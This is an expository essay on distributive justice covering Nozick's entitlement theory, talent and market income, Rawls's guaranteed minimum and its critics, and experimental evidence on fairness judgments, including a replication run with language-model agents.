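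People with different talents can all benefit by combining them. Rawls describes a group of musicians who could each have learned any instrument in the orchestra equally well. Each perfects one, and together they can perform what none of them could alone. He also mentions comparative advantage, the economic principle that two people can both gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything.

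Suppose Ann can bake 6 loaves or catch 6 fish in a day, while Ben can bake 2 loaves or catch 4 fish. If each spends half the day on each job, together they produce 4 loaves and 5 fish. If Ben only fishes, and Ann bakes for five-sixths of the day and fishes for the rest, they produce 5 loaves and 5 fish. The extra loaf exists because their talents differ, and neither Ann's talents nor Ben's determine who should have it.

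But Ann and Ben could have had the other nine items without each other. Sharing the extra loaf fairly is a much smaller demand than opening all income from talent to redistribution, and Nozick would let them divide even that loaf by whatever bargain they struck. In a modern economy hardly anyone could earn a living alone, so the jointly produced part is far larger, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

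Nozick had also asked why liberty should rule out a head tax on talent but allow other taxes on the talented. Rawls discusses head taxes and the priority of liberty in a short section, and the difference between the taxes is fairly clear. A surgeon who owes a fixed sum for her ability may not earn enough as a gardener to pay it. If she is taxed only on what she earns, she can change jobs and owe less.

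The political philosopher Michael Sandel questioned the idea of a common asset in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982). He argued that even if individuals do not deserve their talents, society does not necessarily have a better claim to them. To treat the benefits of those talents as common, Rawls would have to assume a community so close that sharing them does not use some members for the sake of others. Sandel thought Rawls's individualism ruled out such a community.

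The restatement avoids part of this criticism because it names no collective owner of talents. But the remark about a common asset then gives Rawls little reply to Nozick. Rawls says the remark explains what people accept when they agree to the difference principle, and that he does not derive the principle from it. He grants that people own their talents, so he still needs a separate reason why they may not keep everything those talents earn.

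### From talent to market income

Barbara Fried (1995), in *Wilt Chamberlain Revisited*, offers a reason of this kind. According to a libertarian reply, *"Wilt Chamberlain Revisited" Revisited*, she argues that owners have a right to the things they own but not to their "surplus value", which comes from scarcity and not from the owner's labour. Chamberlain, the basketball player in Nozick's example, may own his body and his skill, but he did not make basketball popular or make other tall, agile players rare. If a thousand others could play as well, his pay would fall, although his talent and training would be the same.

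Legal rules affect Chamberlain's pay too. In Nozick's example, a million spectators pay him 25 cents each. The other figures below are invented, and he plays the same games in every case.

| Rule | Chamberlain's earnings |
|---|---|
| Clubs compete freely for players | 1,000,000 × $0.25 = $250,000 |
| His club may keep him for life, and pays him 6 cents a spectator | 1,000,000 × $0.06 = $60,000 |
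| Clubs compete freely, and he also has an exclusive right to sell broadcasts to 2,000,000 viewers at 10 cents each | $250,000 + $200,000 = $450,000 |

According to Argument G, the player is entitled to what flows from his talent through the right kind of process, so it matters which of these processes is the right one. Nozick could object to the rule about clubs if the state imposed it by force. But clubs could also agree among themselves not to bid for one another's players, and Nozick has no general objection to voluntary agreements. Nozick's outline of just acquisition and transfer also does not settle whether a player may stop other people from broadcasting his games.

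*"Wilt Chamberlain Revisited" Revisited* argues that Fried's conclusion does not follow from the principles she shares with Locke and Nozick. A libertarian can argue that Chamberlain is entitled to his earnings even if he did not create the demand for basketball, because the spectators chose to pay him, whatever the cause of the price.

I think this is the better libertarian defence, but it depends on what the spectators owned. Nozick lets the reader choose the original distribution, then assumes that everyone may pass on their money without restriction. A supporter of the equity principle could have distributed the money on the condition that part of any payment for inborn talent goes to people with less talent. The spectators would then have no right to transfer the full 25 cents free of tax, so Chamberlain could not acquire a right to the full amount from them.

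The philosopher John Christman reaches a similar conclusion by dividing ownership into two parts. *Control rights* let an owner possess and use a thing and decide who else may use it. *Income rights* let the owner keep the income from trading it. He argues that control protects a person's independence, while income from trade also depends on other people's tastes, on competitors and on the rules of the market. Someone could therefore have full control over her talents without a right to all the income they produce.

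Under the equity principle, the talented hard worker in the four-person example pays a tax of 20 on the 100 she earns. Suppose she would do the same work for as little as 75. The other 25 is what economists call *rent*, meaning pay above the amount needed to attract someone to the work. She has 80 after the tax, so she keeps doing the work, and she still decides what to do and for whom.

If she would do the work only for 90 or more, the same tax would make her give it up, and customers willing to pay her 100 would go without. In that case, limiting her income also limits the exchanges she can make. Christman's distinction works well for taxes on rent, but a tax office cannot know the lowest wage each person would have accepted. Libertarians can fairly reply that setting one's own terms is part of controlling one's labour.

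In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue more broadly that people have no moral claim to their pre-tax income that the state must justify overriding. Pre-tax incomes depend on courts, contract law, patents and a stable currency, and governments need taxes to provide these. Without taxes, most people would earn far less than their present gross salary. Murphy and Nagel therefore think we should judge the system of property and taxation as a whole, rather than ask how much each tax takes from income that already belonged to someone.

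A libertarian can answer that a right may exist before the state that enforces it. Police protect people from assault, but that does not make people's bodies public property. The comparison is less convincing for salaries. People know roughly what assault is without consulting a statute, but they cannot work out from first principles how long a patent should last or whether clubs may refuse to compete for players. Still, Murphy and Nagel's argument does not show that any particular tax is fair, so a system with low taxes and strong property rights remains one of the options to compare.

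A more familiar argument is that high earners owe society for the roads, schools and courts they have used. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, replies that this claim faces serious economic and philosophical puzzles. One is why Chamberlain should owe more than a mediocre player who used the same roads and courts. A supporter could answer that Chamberlain gained more from them, but would then need to explain why payment should depend on gain, when shops charge rich and poor customers the same price.

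The article also rejects Rawls's objection to morally arbitrary factors and concludes that there is still no rationale for redistribution. This conclusion is premature, because Murphy and Nagel question whether Chamberlain's gross income was his in the first place. They do not argue that he owes payment for public services, so answering the argument about roads does not settle their question.

### Self-ownership and the natural world

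Cohen distinguishes the libertarian belief that people own themselves from the further belief that they can come to own very unequal amounts of the world's resources. Left-libertarians accept only the first. They include Hillel Steiner, Michael Otsuka and Vallentyne, whose reconstruction of Nozick's theory added the principle of initial rights.

Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, argues that since nothing can be made from nothing, every manufactured thing is made, directly or indirectly, from natural resources. A title to it can therefore be no better than the titles to those resources. Like Locke, he holds that people who appropriate natural resources must leave "enough and as good" for others. Once people have appropriated all natural resources, he thinks this requirement entitles each person to an equal share of their value. Owners would pay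 that value into a fund, ultimately a global one, and everyone would receive an unconditional grant of capital.

Steiner's treatment of talent comes from a puzzle about self-ownership. If people own what they make, parents seem to own their children. Sir Robert Filmer, a royalist opponent of Locke's ideas, used the same principle to defend absolute monarchy, arguing that God made humankind and gave it to Adam, whose title passed down to a single living heir. Steiner answers that parents make a child from both their labour and genetic information, which nobody made and which was passed down from creatures that were not persons. He counts this information as a natural resource, so the rules for natural resources can limit parents' rights and end them when the child becomes an adult.

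Steiner could simply have declared that everyone owns themselves. He thinks this would leave libertarians unable to say why labour creates a title in other cases but not in this one.

If genes are a natural resource, parents owe the fund the value of the genes they use to conceive a child. In the four-person example, suppose that each person is the only child of a different family and that the genes for talent are worth 40. Each pair of parents with a talented child pays 40 into the fund, which returns 20 to each of the four families. The families with talented children lose 20 each and the others gain 20 each, the same amounts that the equity principle transfers. But here the parents pay, and the talented children can keep whatever they later earn or choose not to work at all.

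Steiner rejects direct compulsory transfers from the able to the disabled because the able would have to use their abilities to pay, and he wants a brilliant brain surgeon to be free to become a mediocre poet. He also disagrees with Rawls about which abilities count as circumstances. Steiner counts only the genetic part of ability, because parents choose to teach their children and pay for music lessons. Roemer's version of the equity principle treats parents' choices as circumstances too, because the child cannot control them. Steiner's tax would therefore leave in place some advantages that Roemer would remove.

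The tax would be very hard to apply. Parents don't know which genes a child will inherit, and the value of those genes depends on which abilities will be well paid decades later. It also seems harsh to bill parents for a result they did not choose, even if a gifted child benefits them.

Other left-libertarians would divide natural resources unequally. In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Otsuka imagines an island where disabled people own the beaches and able-bodied people own the farmland. The able-bodied willingly supply food in exchange for access to the sea, so nobody forces them to work for others. Vallentyne favours using natural resources to make people's opportunities for wellbeing more equal. Both approaches allow larger corrections for bad luck than equal shares would.

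Edward Feser, then a defender of Nozick's kind of libertarianism, argued in 2005 that taking an unowned thing cannot be unjust, because nobody has a claim to it that the taker could violate. If he is right, the demand for equal shares has no basis. But the argument also undermines Nozick's own condition that taking an unowned thing must not leave others worse off.

Cohen raises a different difficulty by imagining two people, Able and Infirm, who jointly own all the land. Able can farm and Infirm cannot work, but Able needs Infirm's permission to use the land, so Infirm can demand a large part of the crop. Able owns himself, yet his talent gives him little advantage. A libertarian might object that this makes self-ownership worthless. Cohen replies that a worker with no property is in a similar position, since he also needs an owner's permission before he can use his powers to make a living.

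### The strength of Nozick's rights

In his 1975 review of Nozick's book, "Libertarianism without Foundations", Nagel objected that Nozick draws his conclusions from extremely strong individual rights without explaining where those rights come from or why they should be so strong. Someone might have an almost absolute right not to be killed or tortured, but a much weaker right to keep every dollar they earn.

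Nozick says that people lead separate lives, so nobody may be sacrificed for others. Vallentyne agrees that this supports some strong protection for individuals, but not that it supports nearly absolute protection. For example, it may be permissible to take someone's gun without permission to save ten innocent people from a murderer. He calls this *infringing* a right without *violating* it, because the act is conclusively justified. The owner would typically still be owed an apology or compensation. If property rights can be justifiably infringed, the last step of argument G, that entitlement overrides any presumption of equality, needs its own defence.

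Vallentyne also notes that Nozick considers only rights that protect choices. Rights could instead protect interests, in which case infants could have them before they could make choices. Nozick does not argue against this possibility. If people in severe need also had such rights, taxing others to help them might be a way of respecting rights.

Mack tries to supply the missing foundation by arguing that each person has their own life to live and ends to pursue, and that others must respect this by leaving them in charge of their body and labour. This is a plausible basis for letting people choose their work, but it is harder to see how it could show that a basketball player is entitled to $250,000 rather than $200,000.

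In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick himself described his earlier libertarian position as seriously inadequate, partly because it neglected how people express their ties to one another through politics. He also suggested a tax that would let people bequeath what they had earned themselves but not what they had inherited. This would weaken his earlier defence of inherited wealth much more than his defence of earnings from talent. In a 2001 interview he said that rumours of his break with libertarianism were exaggerated, so it would be wrong to treat the book as a full retraction.

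### Experiments on talent and effort

Much of Nozick's case rests on examples that he expects readers to judge as he does. Economists have tested whether people judge this way by letting them divide money that they or others have earned.

In *Responsibility for what?*, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden (2010) made participants' earnings depend on working time, productivity and price. After a production phase, participants divided the money in a dictator game, in which one person decides the split. The researchers used these decisions to estimate which factors participants held each other responsible for. They also compared business students at different stages of their studies with former students who had several years of work experience.

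The three factors correspond to different parts of the dispute with Nozick. Working time is mostly a choice, productivity can reflect talent, and price is closest to the market conditions that Fried emphasises. Someone who rewards time and productivity but ignores price accepts that talented people may be rewarded for their talent, but not that they should get its full market return. Drucker (2025) reports in *Difficult Merits* that only a small and statistically insignificant share of the 2010 participants held people responsible for working time but not for productivity. Hardly any of them, then, separated effort from talent as the equity principle requires when talent counts as a circumstance.

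Drucker ran two experiments in which 500 participants in the United States made the final decisions. They turned letters into numbers for 15 minutes and earned a fixed amount for each completed task. In one experiment, she randomly gave some people longer, harder tasks. In the other, everyone's tasks were the same length, but she told participants whether each worker's productivity was low, medium or high, based on how quickly the worker had earlier completed ten tasks. Some participants, called spectators, divided other people's earnings and had no money of their own at stake.

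Spectators gave some compensation for hard tasks, raising the disadvantaged workers' average share of the pair's income from 39 to 44 per cent, but none for low productivity, where the disadvantaged workers' share stayed at 44 per cent. Drucker estimates that in the productivity experiment 87 per cent of spectators accepted inequality based on performance, 13 per cent always wanted equal incomes, and none adjusted incomes for productivity. Her participants also rated how fair various causes of income inequality were on a scale from 0 to 10, and hard work averaged 7.38, talent 6.76 and luck 2.68.

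These results seem to favour Nozick over the equity principle, but speed can reflect effort as well as ability, and spectators may have thought the slower workers had not tried. Pogliano (2024), in *Born That Way*, tested the genetic part more directly by changing spectators' beliefs about how far genes affect performance before they redistributed earnings from a mathematical task. According to Drucker, those who learned that genes play a major role gave significantly more to the less productive worker. Some people who accept inequality due to talent may therefore do so partly because they underestimate how much of that talent is inherited.

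In *The talent paradox* (2025), Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed Americans and found that they accept inequality caused by talent more readily than inequality caused by luck. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much control respondents thought people had over each. The researchers also ran an experiment to find out why. In the abstract of the published version, reproduced in the Norwegian School of Economics' *The Talent Paradox* (2026), they suggest that people see someone who has acted on a talent as owning its fruits, even if the talent itself is beyond that person's control.

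This is close to Nozick's view that people can be entitled to what they gain from a talent they did nothing to earn. But it made no difference to participants whether the talent came from a personal or an impersonal characteristic. If they were thinking of self-ownership, we might expect a personal characteristic to count for more. Their reason seems to be that someone has done something with the talent, which is partly a judgment about effort.

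NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions* (2026) reports two experiments with more than 7,000 Americans, who widely accepted extreme inequality of earnings even when the winner only slightly outperformed the runner-up. This is evidence that the public would not share Fried's doubts about high market returns. It does not answer those doubts, because people may accept the rules of a contest without having considered what contestants would have earned under other rules.

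### Using a talent and keeping its full price

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that people may decide how to use their talents. Rawls protects this freedom through the basic liberties, Christman through control rights, and Steiner through self-ownership. The claim that people are entitled to the full market return on their talents is much harder to defend. Its defender has to show that the market rules are right, that owners may transfer money unconditionally, and that the resulting rights are strong enough to override other moral claims. Nozick does not establish all of this, so what remains of his objection mainly concerns people's control over their talents.

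The claim to use one's talents freely still restricts what a government may do under the equity principle. In the version of the four-person example where talent pays mainly through work, the state could take 40 from the talented hard worker and 20 from the talented idler, or a flat 30 from each. The flat payment has the advantage of not taxing effort, but a talented person who earned nothing would still owe 30 and might have to take a job to pay it. Anyone who accepts the claim therefore has a strong reason to prefer the tax on earnings, even though it falls more heavily on the person who works harder.

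The claim also limits that tax. If the state took nearly everything a surgeon earned from her ability, she could choose surgery only if she were willing to do it for almost nothing. A right to use one's talents must therefore include a right to some of what they earn, although it does not determine how much.

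## What Rawls said about a guaranteed minimum

A right to use one's talents is compatible with taxing the income they produce, and those taxes could fund a minimum income for everyone. CCC's second objection is that people should be guaranteed "a minimum level of welfare irrespective of circumstance or effort". Rawls calls for a guaranteed minimum in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which CCC cites as its source, but he measures it in goods rather than welfare and derives its level from another principle. In later work, he also denied it to people who could work but chose not to.

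### Choosing principles behind a veil

Rawls asks which principles people would agree on if they had to settle the basic rules of their society before knowing their own place in it. He calls this imaginary situation the *original position*. The people in it know general facts about economics and psychology, but a *veil of ignorance* hides their class, talents, aims in life and generation from them. The veil prevents them from tailoring the rules to their own case. Without it, someone who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and someone who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite.

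Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote. The second combines fair equality of opportunity with the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they do as much as possible for the least advantaged. The liberties take priority, so a government may not trade them for higher incomes.

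Rawls's 1971 argument relies largely on caution. He compares the choice to one made under the *maximin rule*, where people pick the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. In his illustration, one decision could bring a loss of $700 or gains of $800 or $1,200, a second could bring a loss of $800 or gains of $700 or $1,400, and a third could bring gains of $500, $600 or $800. Someone following the rule would choose the third, because its worst outcome is a gain of $500.

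Rawls thinks the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome, is wrong for most decisions. He thinks it makes sense when people cannot estimate the odds, care little about gains above what they can be sure of, and might end up with something they could hardly accept if they chose differently. He holds that the original position has all three features. Other principles might permit serious losses of liberty, whereas his two principles secure a "satisfactory minimum" of liberties and opportunities as well as money.

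### How high the floor should be

Rawls discusses the minimum income later in the book, where he describes the institutions of a just society. He divides the government's economic work among several branches, including one that keeps markets competitive and another that aims at full employment. The *transfer branch* provides the minimum and so "guarantees a certain level of well-being". It could pay family allowances and sickness benefits, or top up low incomes through a negative income tax. Rawls prefers transfers to a minimum wage because markets take no account of need, and he thinks a separate institution can deal with it better. He adds that once the minimum is in place, it may be perfectly fair to let the market determine the rest of people's incomes.

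Rawls considers two common-sense ways to set the minimum. It could rise with the country's average wealth, or it could match what people have come to expect. He finds the first too imprecise because it doesn't specify how the minimum depends on the average, and he objects that the second gives no way to tell whether people's expectations are reasonable. He instead derives the minimum from the difference principle, which sets it at the level that gives the least advantaged the best long-term prospects, counting both wages and transfers.

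In the four-person example, the total income was fixed at 240, so this rule would give everyone 60. But Rawls expects high taxes to shrink the total. In the invented figures below, society has two groups of equal size. The less advantaged earn 10 each at every tax rate. The more advantaged earn less as the tax on their earnings rises, and the state gives all the revenue to the less advantaged.

| Tax rate | Earnings of the more advantaged | Transfer | Final income, less advantaged | Final income, more advantaged | Average income |
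|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0 | 10 | 200 | 105 |
| 10% | 190 | 19 | 29 | 171 | 100 |
| 20% | 175 | 35 | 45 | 140 | 92.5 |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | 55 | 105 | 80 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 55 |

Each increase in the tax rate up to 30 per cent helps the less advantaged. At 40 per cent, the more advantaged earn so much less that the transfer falls, and both groups lose. Under the difference principle, the right rate is therefore 30 per cent, which gives a minimum of 55. Rawls adds a second limit, which may apply at a lower tax rate. Each generation must save enough for the next, and a tax is too high if it prevents this, although he admits he can't give a precise rate of saving.

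Rawls's minimum is thus the highest the economy can sustain over time. This is much more demanding than an ordinary minimum. If 25 is enough to live on, a government that only wants everyone to have enough can stop at a tax of 10 per cent, but the difference principle requires it to raise the tax to 30 per cent.

### Primary goods and welfare

Economists usually use "welfare" to mean how far people get what they want, or how satisfied they are. Rawls's phrase "a certain level of well-being" sounds similar, but he measures people's shares in *primary goods*, which are things people want more of, whatever else they want. They include basic liberties, opportunities, positions of authority, money and self-respect. He writes that his principles "do not even mention the amount or the distribution of welfare".

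Suppose two people each have an income of 55. One is content with a small flat and a library card, and the other is miserable without good wine. A guaranteed minimum defined by satisfaction might entitle the wine lover to more money. Rawls would give both the same amount, because he assumes that people can adjust their aims to their means. Once the shares are fair, he does not ask how much satisfaction each person gets from them.

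Primary goods are also easier to compare than satisfaction. A government following the difference principle needs to identify the worst-off group and judge whether a policy improves its share. A government maximising satisfaction would have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. One proposed method assigns 0 to each person's worst possible situation and 1 to the best. Rawls points out that people with simple wants then get close to 1 easily, so a government could raise the total by teaching everyone to want less. Even if satisfaction were easy to measure, he would deny that maximising it is the aim of justice.

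The economist Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Someone with a severe disability may need far more than 55 to live as well as a healthy person does on 55, and a floor measured in income ignores this difference. Rawls begins by assuming that all citizens can cooperate normally over a complete life, which postpones the problem. CCC's word "welfare" would cover such a case better than Rawls's measure.

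### A floor with the highest average

*A Theory of Justice* also argues against a view that guarantees a minimum without relying on the difference principle. Supporters of this view accept the equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, but they would replace the difference principle with maximising average utility, or satisfaction, provided that nobody falls below the minimum. In his 2001 restatement, Rawls calls this view *restricted utility* and regards it as the strongest rival to his own among those that give utility a prominent role.

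The tax example shows how a guaranteed minimum works if income stands in for utility. Without a floor, the highest average income is 105, which is reached with no tax and leaves the less advantaged with only 10. A floor of 25 leads to a tax of 10 per cent, and a floor of 45 to 20 per cent. A floor of 50 leads to 30 per cent, the same tax that the difference principle leads to.

Rawls's main objection in 1971 was that supporters of a guaranteed minimum have to say how high it should be. If they can only answer that some level seems reasonable, Rawls suspected, they may be relying on the difference principle without knowing it. He also objected that average utility is so vague that powerful groups can claim their gains outweigh other people's losses, and nobody can prove them wrong. But he admitted that a view of this kind is much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism, because it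 already protects the basic liberties.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied in 1986, in "John Rawls and the Social Minimum", that a guaranteed minimum can have its own justification, and that it should cover the needs people must meet to lead a decent life. *What About a Social Minimum?*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that a society committed to Waldron's minimum must make sure the poor have what they need but may let the gap between rich and poor grow.

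Waldron also used one of Rawls's arguments against him. The parties in the original position have to make an agreement they can keep, even if they turn out to be at the bottom of society. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping it the *strains of commitment*. Under plain utilitarianism, the people who lose out could find the agreement too hard to keep. But if everyone's needs are met, Waldron argued, even those at the bottom can accept the rules, so the parties have no reason to insist on more.

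Rawls accepted that Waldron's floor is a distinct idea and that his own 1971 claim was mistaken. He also granted that a floor removes the worst risks, so one of the three conditions for using maximin no longer holds. His new case rests mainly on *reciprocity*, the idea that everyone who does their part in social cooperation should benefit from it, with equal division as the starting point.

In the tax example, cutting the rate from 40 to 30 per cent benefits both groups. Cutting it again, to 10 per cent, raises the more advantaged from 105 to 171 but lowers the less advantaged from 55 to 29. Restricted utility with a floor of 25 recommends this second cut, since the average rises from 80 to 100. Rawls objects that it requires people who have less to give up more, for their whole lives, so that others can gain. They would have to do so out of sympathy with those who gain, and he thinks sympathy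 is a much weaker motive than the readiness to return a benefit. The difference principle also requires a sacrifice from the more advantaged, who forgo 66, but they still have almost twice as much as the others.

He also says the strains of commitment can become too great in two ways. People may grow so bitter that they are ready to protest violently, or they may withdraw and stop thinking of society's principles as their own. He grants that meeting basic needs prevents the first but doubts that it prevents the second, because he wants even the worst off to regard themselves as full members of society.

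Rawls's argument offers no evidence on whether people withdraw, which is partly an empirical question. Some people might feel excluded even with the highest possible minimum because they have no work or little status, while others might be content with a modest minimum in a country with many millionaires. Rawls calls this comparison "less clear and decisive" than the one with plain utilitarianism. He also concedes that the difference principle may have little public support.

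Rawls's rejection of welfare-state capitalism confirms that he wants more than a guaranteed minimum. He writes that such a system may guarantee a decent minimum that covers everyone's basic needs, but he considers it unjust because it allows a small class to own most of the productive assets and so to control much of political life. He prefers a *property-owning democracy*, which spreads capital and education widely from the start, or a democratic socialism that uses markets.

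### Experiments with groups of students

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested which principle people choose when they don't know what their own income will be, and published the results in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) describe the design and repeat the experiment with AI systems in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*.

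The original participants were university students in the United States, Canada and Poland, in 34 groups of five. They considered four principles:

1. Make the lowest income as high as possible.
2. Make the average income as high as possible.
3. Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing a minimum.
4. Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between rich and poor.

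In the tax example, these would lead to four different rates. The first gives 30 per cent and the second gives 0 per cent. The third gives 10 per cent if the minimum is 25, and the fourth gives 20 per cent if the gap may not exceed 100.

Each student ranked the principles, studied some sample distributions and took a comprehension test. In each of four practice rounds, the student picked a principle, was randomly assigned to one of five income classes and received a dollar for every $10,000 of income. The group then had at least five minutes to agree unanimously on one principle. The stakes were higher, and the students could not see the distributions that would determine their pay. If they failed to agree, their payments were set at random.

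According to Deck and colleagues, 23 of the 34 groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Two groups chose the limit on the gap, one chose the highest average alone, and one chose the highest possible minimum, the option closest to Rawls's difference principle. The other seven did not reach agreement.

This result favours restricted utility over Rawls, but the experiment differs from the original position. Only small sums were at stake, so nobody risked ending up with a life they could hardly accept. The students also knew their own aims and taste for gambling. And Rawls asks what it would be reasonable to agree to, while the students could be unreasonable. But he also thinks a theory of justice should fit people's considered judgments, and the result counts against him there. Most of the students, choosing for a whole group without knowing their own place in it, wanted a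 guaranteed minimum but not the highest one.

The experiment has little bearing on effort. A random draw decided each student's income class, so the groups were choosing protection against bad luck. They did not have to decide whether the floor should also protect people who refuse to work.

Deck and colleagues ran 33 groups of AI agents, which were language models playing students. The agents spoke in turn and received only symbolic payments. Twenty-nine groups chose the average with a floor, one chose the highest average and three did not agree. But the results depended heavily on the set-up. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose the highest possible minimum, compared with 4 of 33 with American models. When the researchers wrote the agents' roles in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English.

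The models had no income to lose, and their training text may well have included accounts of the original study, so the 2026 experiment is weak evidence about what people would choose. Deck and colleagues do not treat the models as substitutes for people.

### Basic needs before basic liberties

Rawls eventually accepted a floor as a principle in its own right, though a more limited one. *Social minimum* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) reports that in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he endorsed Rodney Peffer's argument that meeting citizens' basic needs takes priority even over the equal liberties, at least to the extent that citizens must have those needs met to understand their rights and use them well. A starving person, for example, gets little benefit from freedom of the press.

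In the restatement, Rawls also counts a minimum covering basic needs among the *constitutional essentials*. These are matters on which a divided society most urgently needs agreement, and on which citizens can see fairly easily whether the government has complied. He leaves out the difference principle because reasonable people can always dispute which policies do most for the least advantaged.

Rawls comes closest to CCC's sentence with the basic-needs principle, which guarantees everyone a minimum for its own sake rather than as a result of the difference principle. The two principles can operate together. In the tax example, the basic-needs principle might require a minimum of 25 and allow no exceptions for the sake of other goals, and the difference principle would then raise the minimum to 55.

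### The surfers of Malibu

CCC's last phrase is "irrespective of circumstance or effort". The reference to circumstance fits Rawls well, since he wants the minimum to protect people whatever their class or talents. Including effort is a reasonable reading of his 1971 book, which defines the least advantaged simply as those with the smallest share of primary goods. As Pomona College notes, this definition does not distinguish between people who cannot find a market for their skills and people who do not try.

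Critics often complain that welfare rights take from prudent and hard-working people to support others who could have provided for themselves. In his 1973 law review article *In Pursuit of Constitutional Welfare Rights*, Michelman finds an answer in Rawls's focus on the *basic structure*, a society's main institutions taken together. The structure may contain too few secure positions. If ten people compete for eight secure jobs, two will miss out however hard all ten try. This is a good reply where jobs are scarce, but it doesn't justify supporting someone who turns down an available job.

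The economist Richard Musgrave argued in 1974 that if the government looks only at income, someone who could earn a good living but prefers free time will count as poor. Of two equally able people, redistribution then favours the one who prefers leisure to the things money buys. Rawls replied in the same year that leisure could be added to the list of primary goods.

Rawls later explained how this would work. If the standard working day is eight hours, a person who does no work has eight more hours of leisure than a worker. Rawls counts those hours as equal to everything the least advantaged full-time worker receives, which is 55 in the tax example. A man who surfs all day therefore already has the equivalent of 55, and the state owes him nothing. Mandle and Reidy quote Rawls's statement in *Political Liberalism* that people who surf all day off Malibu "would not be entitled to public funds".

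The value Rawls puts on leisure looks too high if it is meant as a price. The worker in the example earns only 10 by working and receives the other 45 as a transfer. At that wage the surfer's eight hours are worth 10, which would leave him 45 short of the worker. Rawls needs the higher figure because he wants the index to express the idea that all citizens should do their part in society's work. He therefore excludes the surfer on grounds of reciprocity, and the value he gives leisure follows from that.

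The rule also needs exceptions. People who look for work and find none have eight extra hours too, so Rawls adds that society must make sure work is generally available. Parents who stay home to bring up children are working without pay, and it would be absurd to count their day as leisure.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs answered Rawls in "Why Surfers Should Be Fed" (1991). He argued that everyone has an equal claim to resources that nobody now alive produced, such as land and inherited wealth, and that a person may take this share as an unconditional income. He included jobs among these resources when there are too few for everyone who wants one. Suppose ten people would each work for as little as 30, but there are only eight jobs, which pay 50. Each jobholder receives 20 more than they would have accepted, which is a rent, and the rents total 160. If the state taxes the rents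 away and divides them equally among the ten and a surfer who never wanted a job, each gets about 14.5. On Van Parijs's view, the surfer is not living off the workers, because he has left his share of the scarce jobs to them.

This argument is strong when applied to a society with lasting unemployment, but Rawls assumes that anyone who wants work can find it. The rent from scarce jobs, and with it the surfer's income, would then be smaller, although good jobs might still be scarce. Van Parijs also starts from equal claims to resources, while Rawls starts from cooperation between people who all contribute. Someone who thinks people must take part in cooperation to share in its benefits will not accept that the surfer can claim his share by staying out of it.

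It is less clear what Rawls would do if the surfer ran out of food. His wording of the basic-needs principle does not mention work, and a hungry surfer is no better able to use his rights than any other hungry person. Mandle and Reidy describe the social minimum as a guarantee that no one "unwillingly" falls below a certain level. On that reading, the surfer has no claim as long as he could take a job. CCC's wording, which guarantees the floor regardless of effort, therefore fits Waldron or Van Parijs better than Rawls after 1974. Waldron bases his floor on needs that idle and hard-working people share, and Van Parijs would pay a basic income to both.

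## Why a guaranteed minimum counts against rewarding effort alone

CCC's second objection can succeed whether or not Rawls held it. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. Under the equity principle, any inequality due to effort is acceptable.
2. Some inequalities due to effort leave people destitute.
3. Equity forbids a society to leave anyone destitute if it can afford to help them.
4. Therefore, equity forbids some inequalities that are acceptable under the equity principle.

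This could mean that the principle is incomplete or that it is false, depending on the sense of "acceptable". If an "acceptable" inequality is only one that lacks the particular unfairness of an inequality due to race or parentage, the principle can be true, and a society just has to add a guaranteed minimum to it. But if "acceptable" means that nobody has any complaint of justice, the principle is false. CCC's cautious wording fits either reading.

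Philosophers know this argument as the *harshness objection*, and they usually direct it at luck egalitarianism.

### Drivers, riders and carers

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, imagines an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. Witnesses tell the police who was at fault, the police tell the ambulance crew, and the crew leave him to die by the road. Because Anderson accepts that crews should in practice rescue everyone and leave blame for later, she also imagines the driver in hospital on a respirator, after a court has found him at fault. On the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, which she finds in the work of Eric Rakowski, he has no claim of justice to further treatment. If he survives but loses his sight, a post office could justly turn away his guide dog while admitting those of people born blind.

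The economist Marc Fleurbaey had published a similar case in 1995. Bert, who had a normal upbringing, seldom wears his motorcycle helmet because he likes to feel the wind in his hair. One morning he ignores his mother's warning, crashes, and needs an expensive operation to survive, but he has no health insurance. Fleurbaey pointed out that equal opportunity gives nobody a duty to pay for Bert, although society treats even criminals when they are injured.

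In *What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?*, Albertsen and Nielsen (2020) distinguish four reasons people may object to these cases: abandoning Bert clashes with common intuitions, the result is terrible, it is out of proportion to his mistake, or it is inconsistent with treating him as a moral equal. They compare him with Bullet Bob, a professional Russian roulette player who suffers a severe injury. Bob's injury is roughly what anyone would expect from his career, so it is not out of proportion to the risks he took. A guaranteed minimum would protect Bob as well as Bert, so its defenders need a reason other than proportion to justify protecting Bob.

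Anderson also discusses people who look after children or sick relatives, unpaid work that leaves them little time for a paid job. Rakowski treats their poverty as the result of a chosen way of life. Arneson and Cohen would not compensate them either. Anderson quotes Roemer's explanation, which is that society "owes people no compensation on account of their moral views".

Unlike the driver, carers have been neither careless nor idle. As Anderson notes, they raise future workers and free other people to take paid jobs. Roemer's method, however, uses income to estimate effort. If sex is one of the listed circumstances, the method corrects for women's lower incomes as a group. But among women with the same background, a full-time carer ranks low because her income is low, so she is counted as having made little effort.

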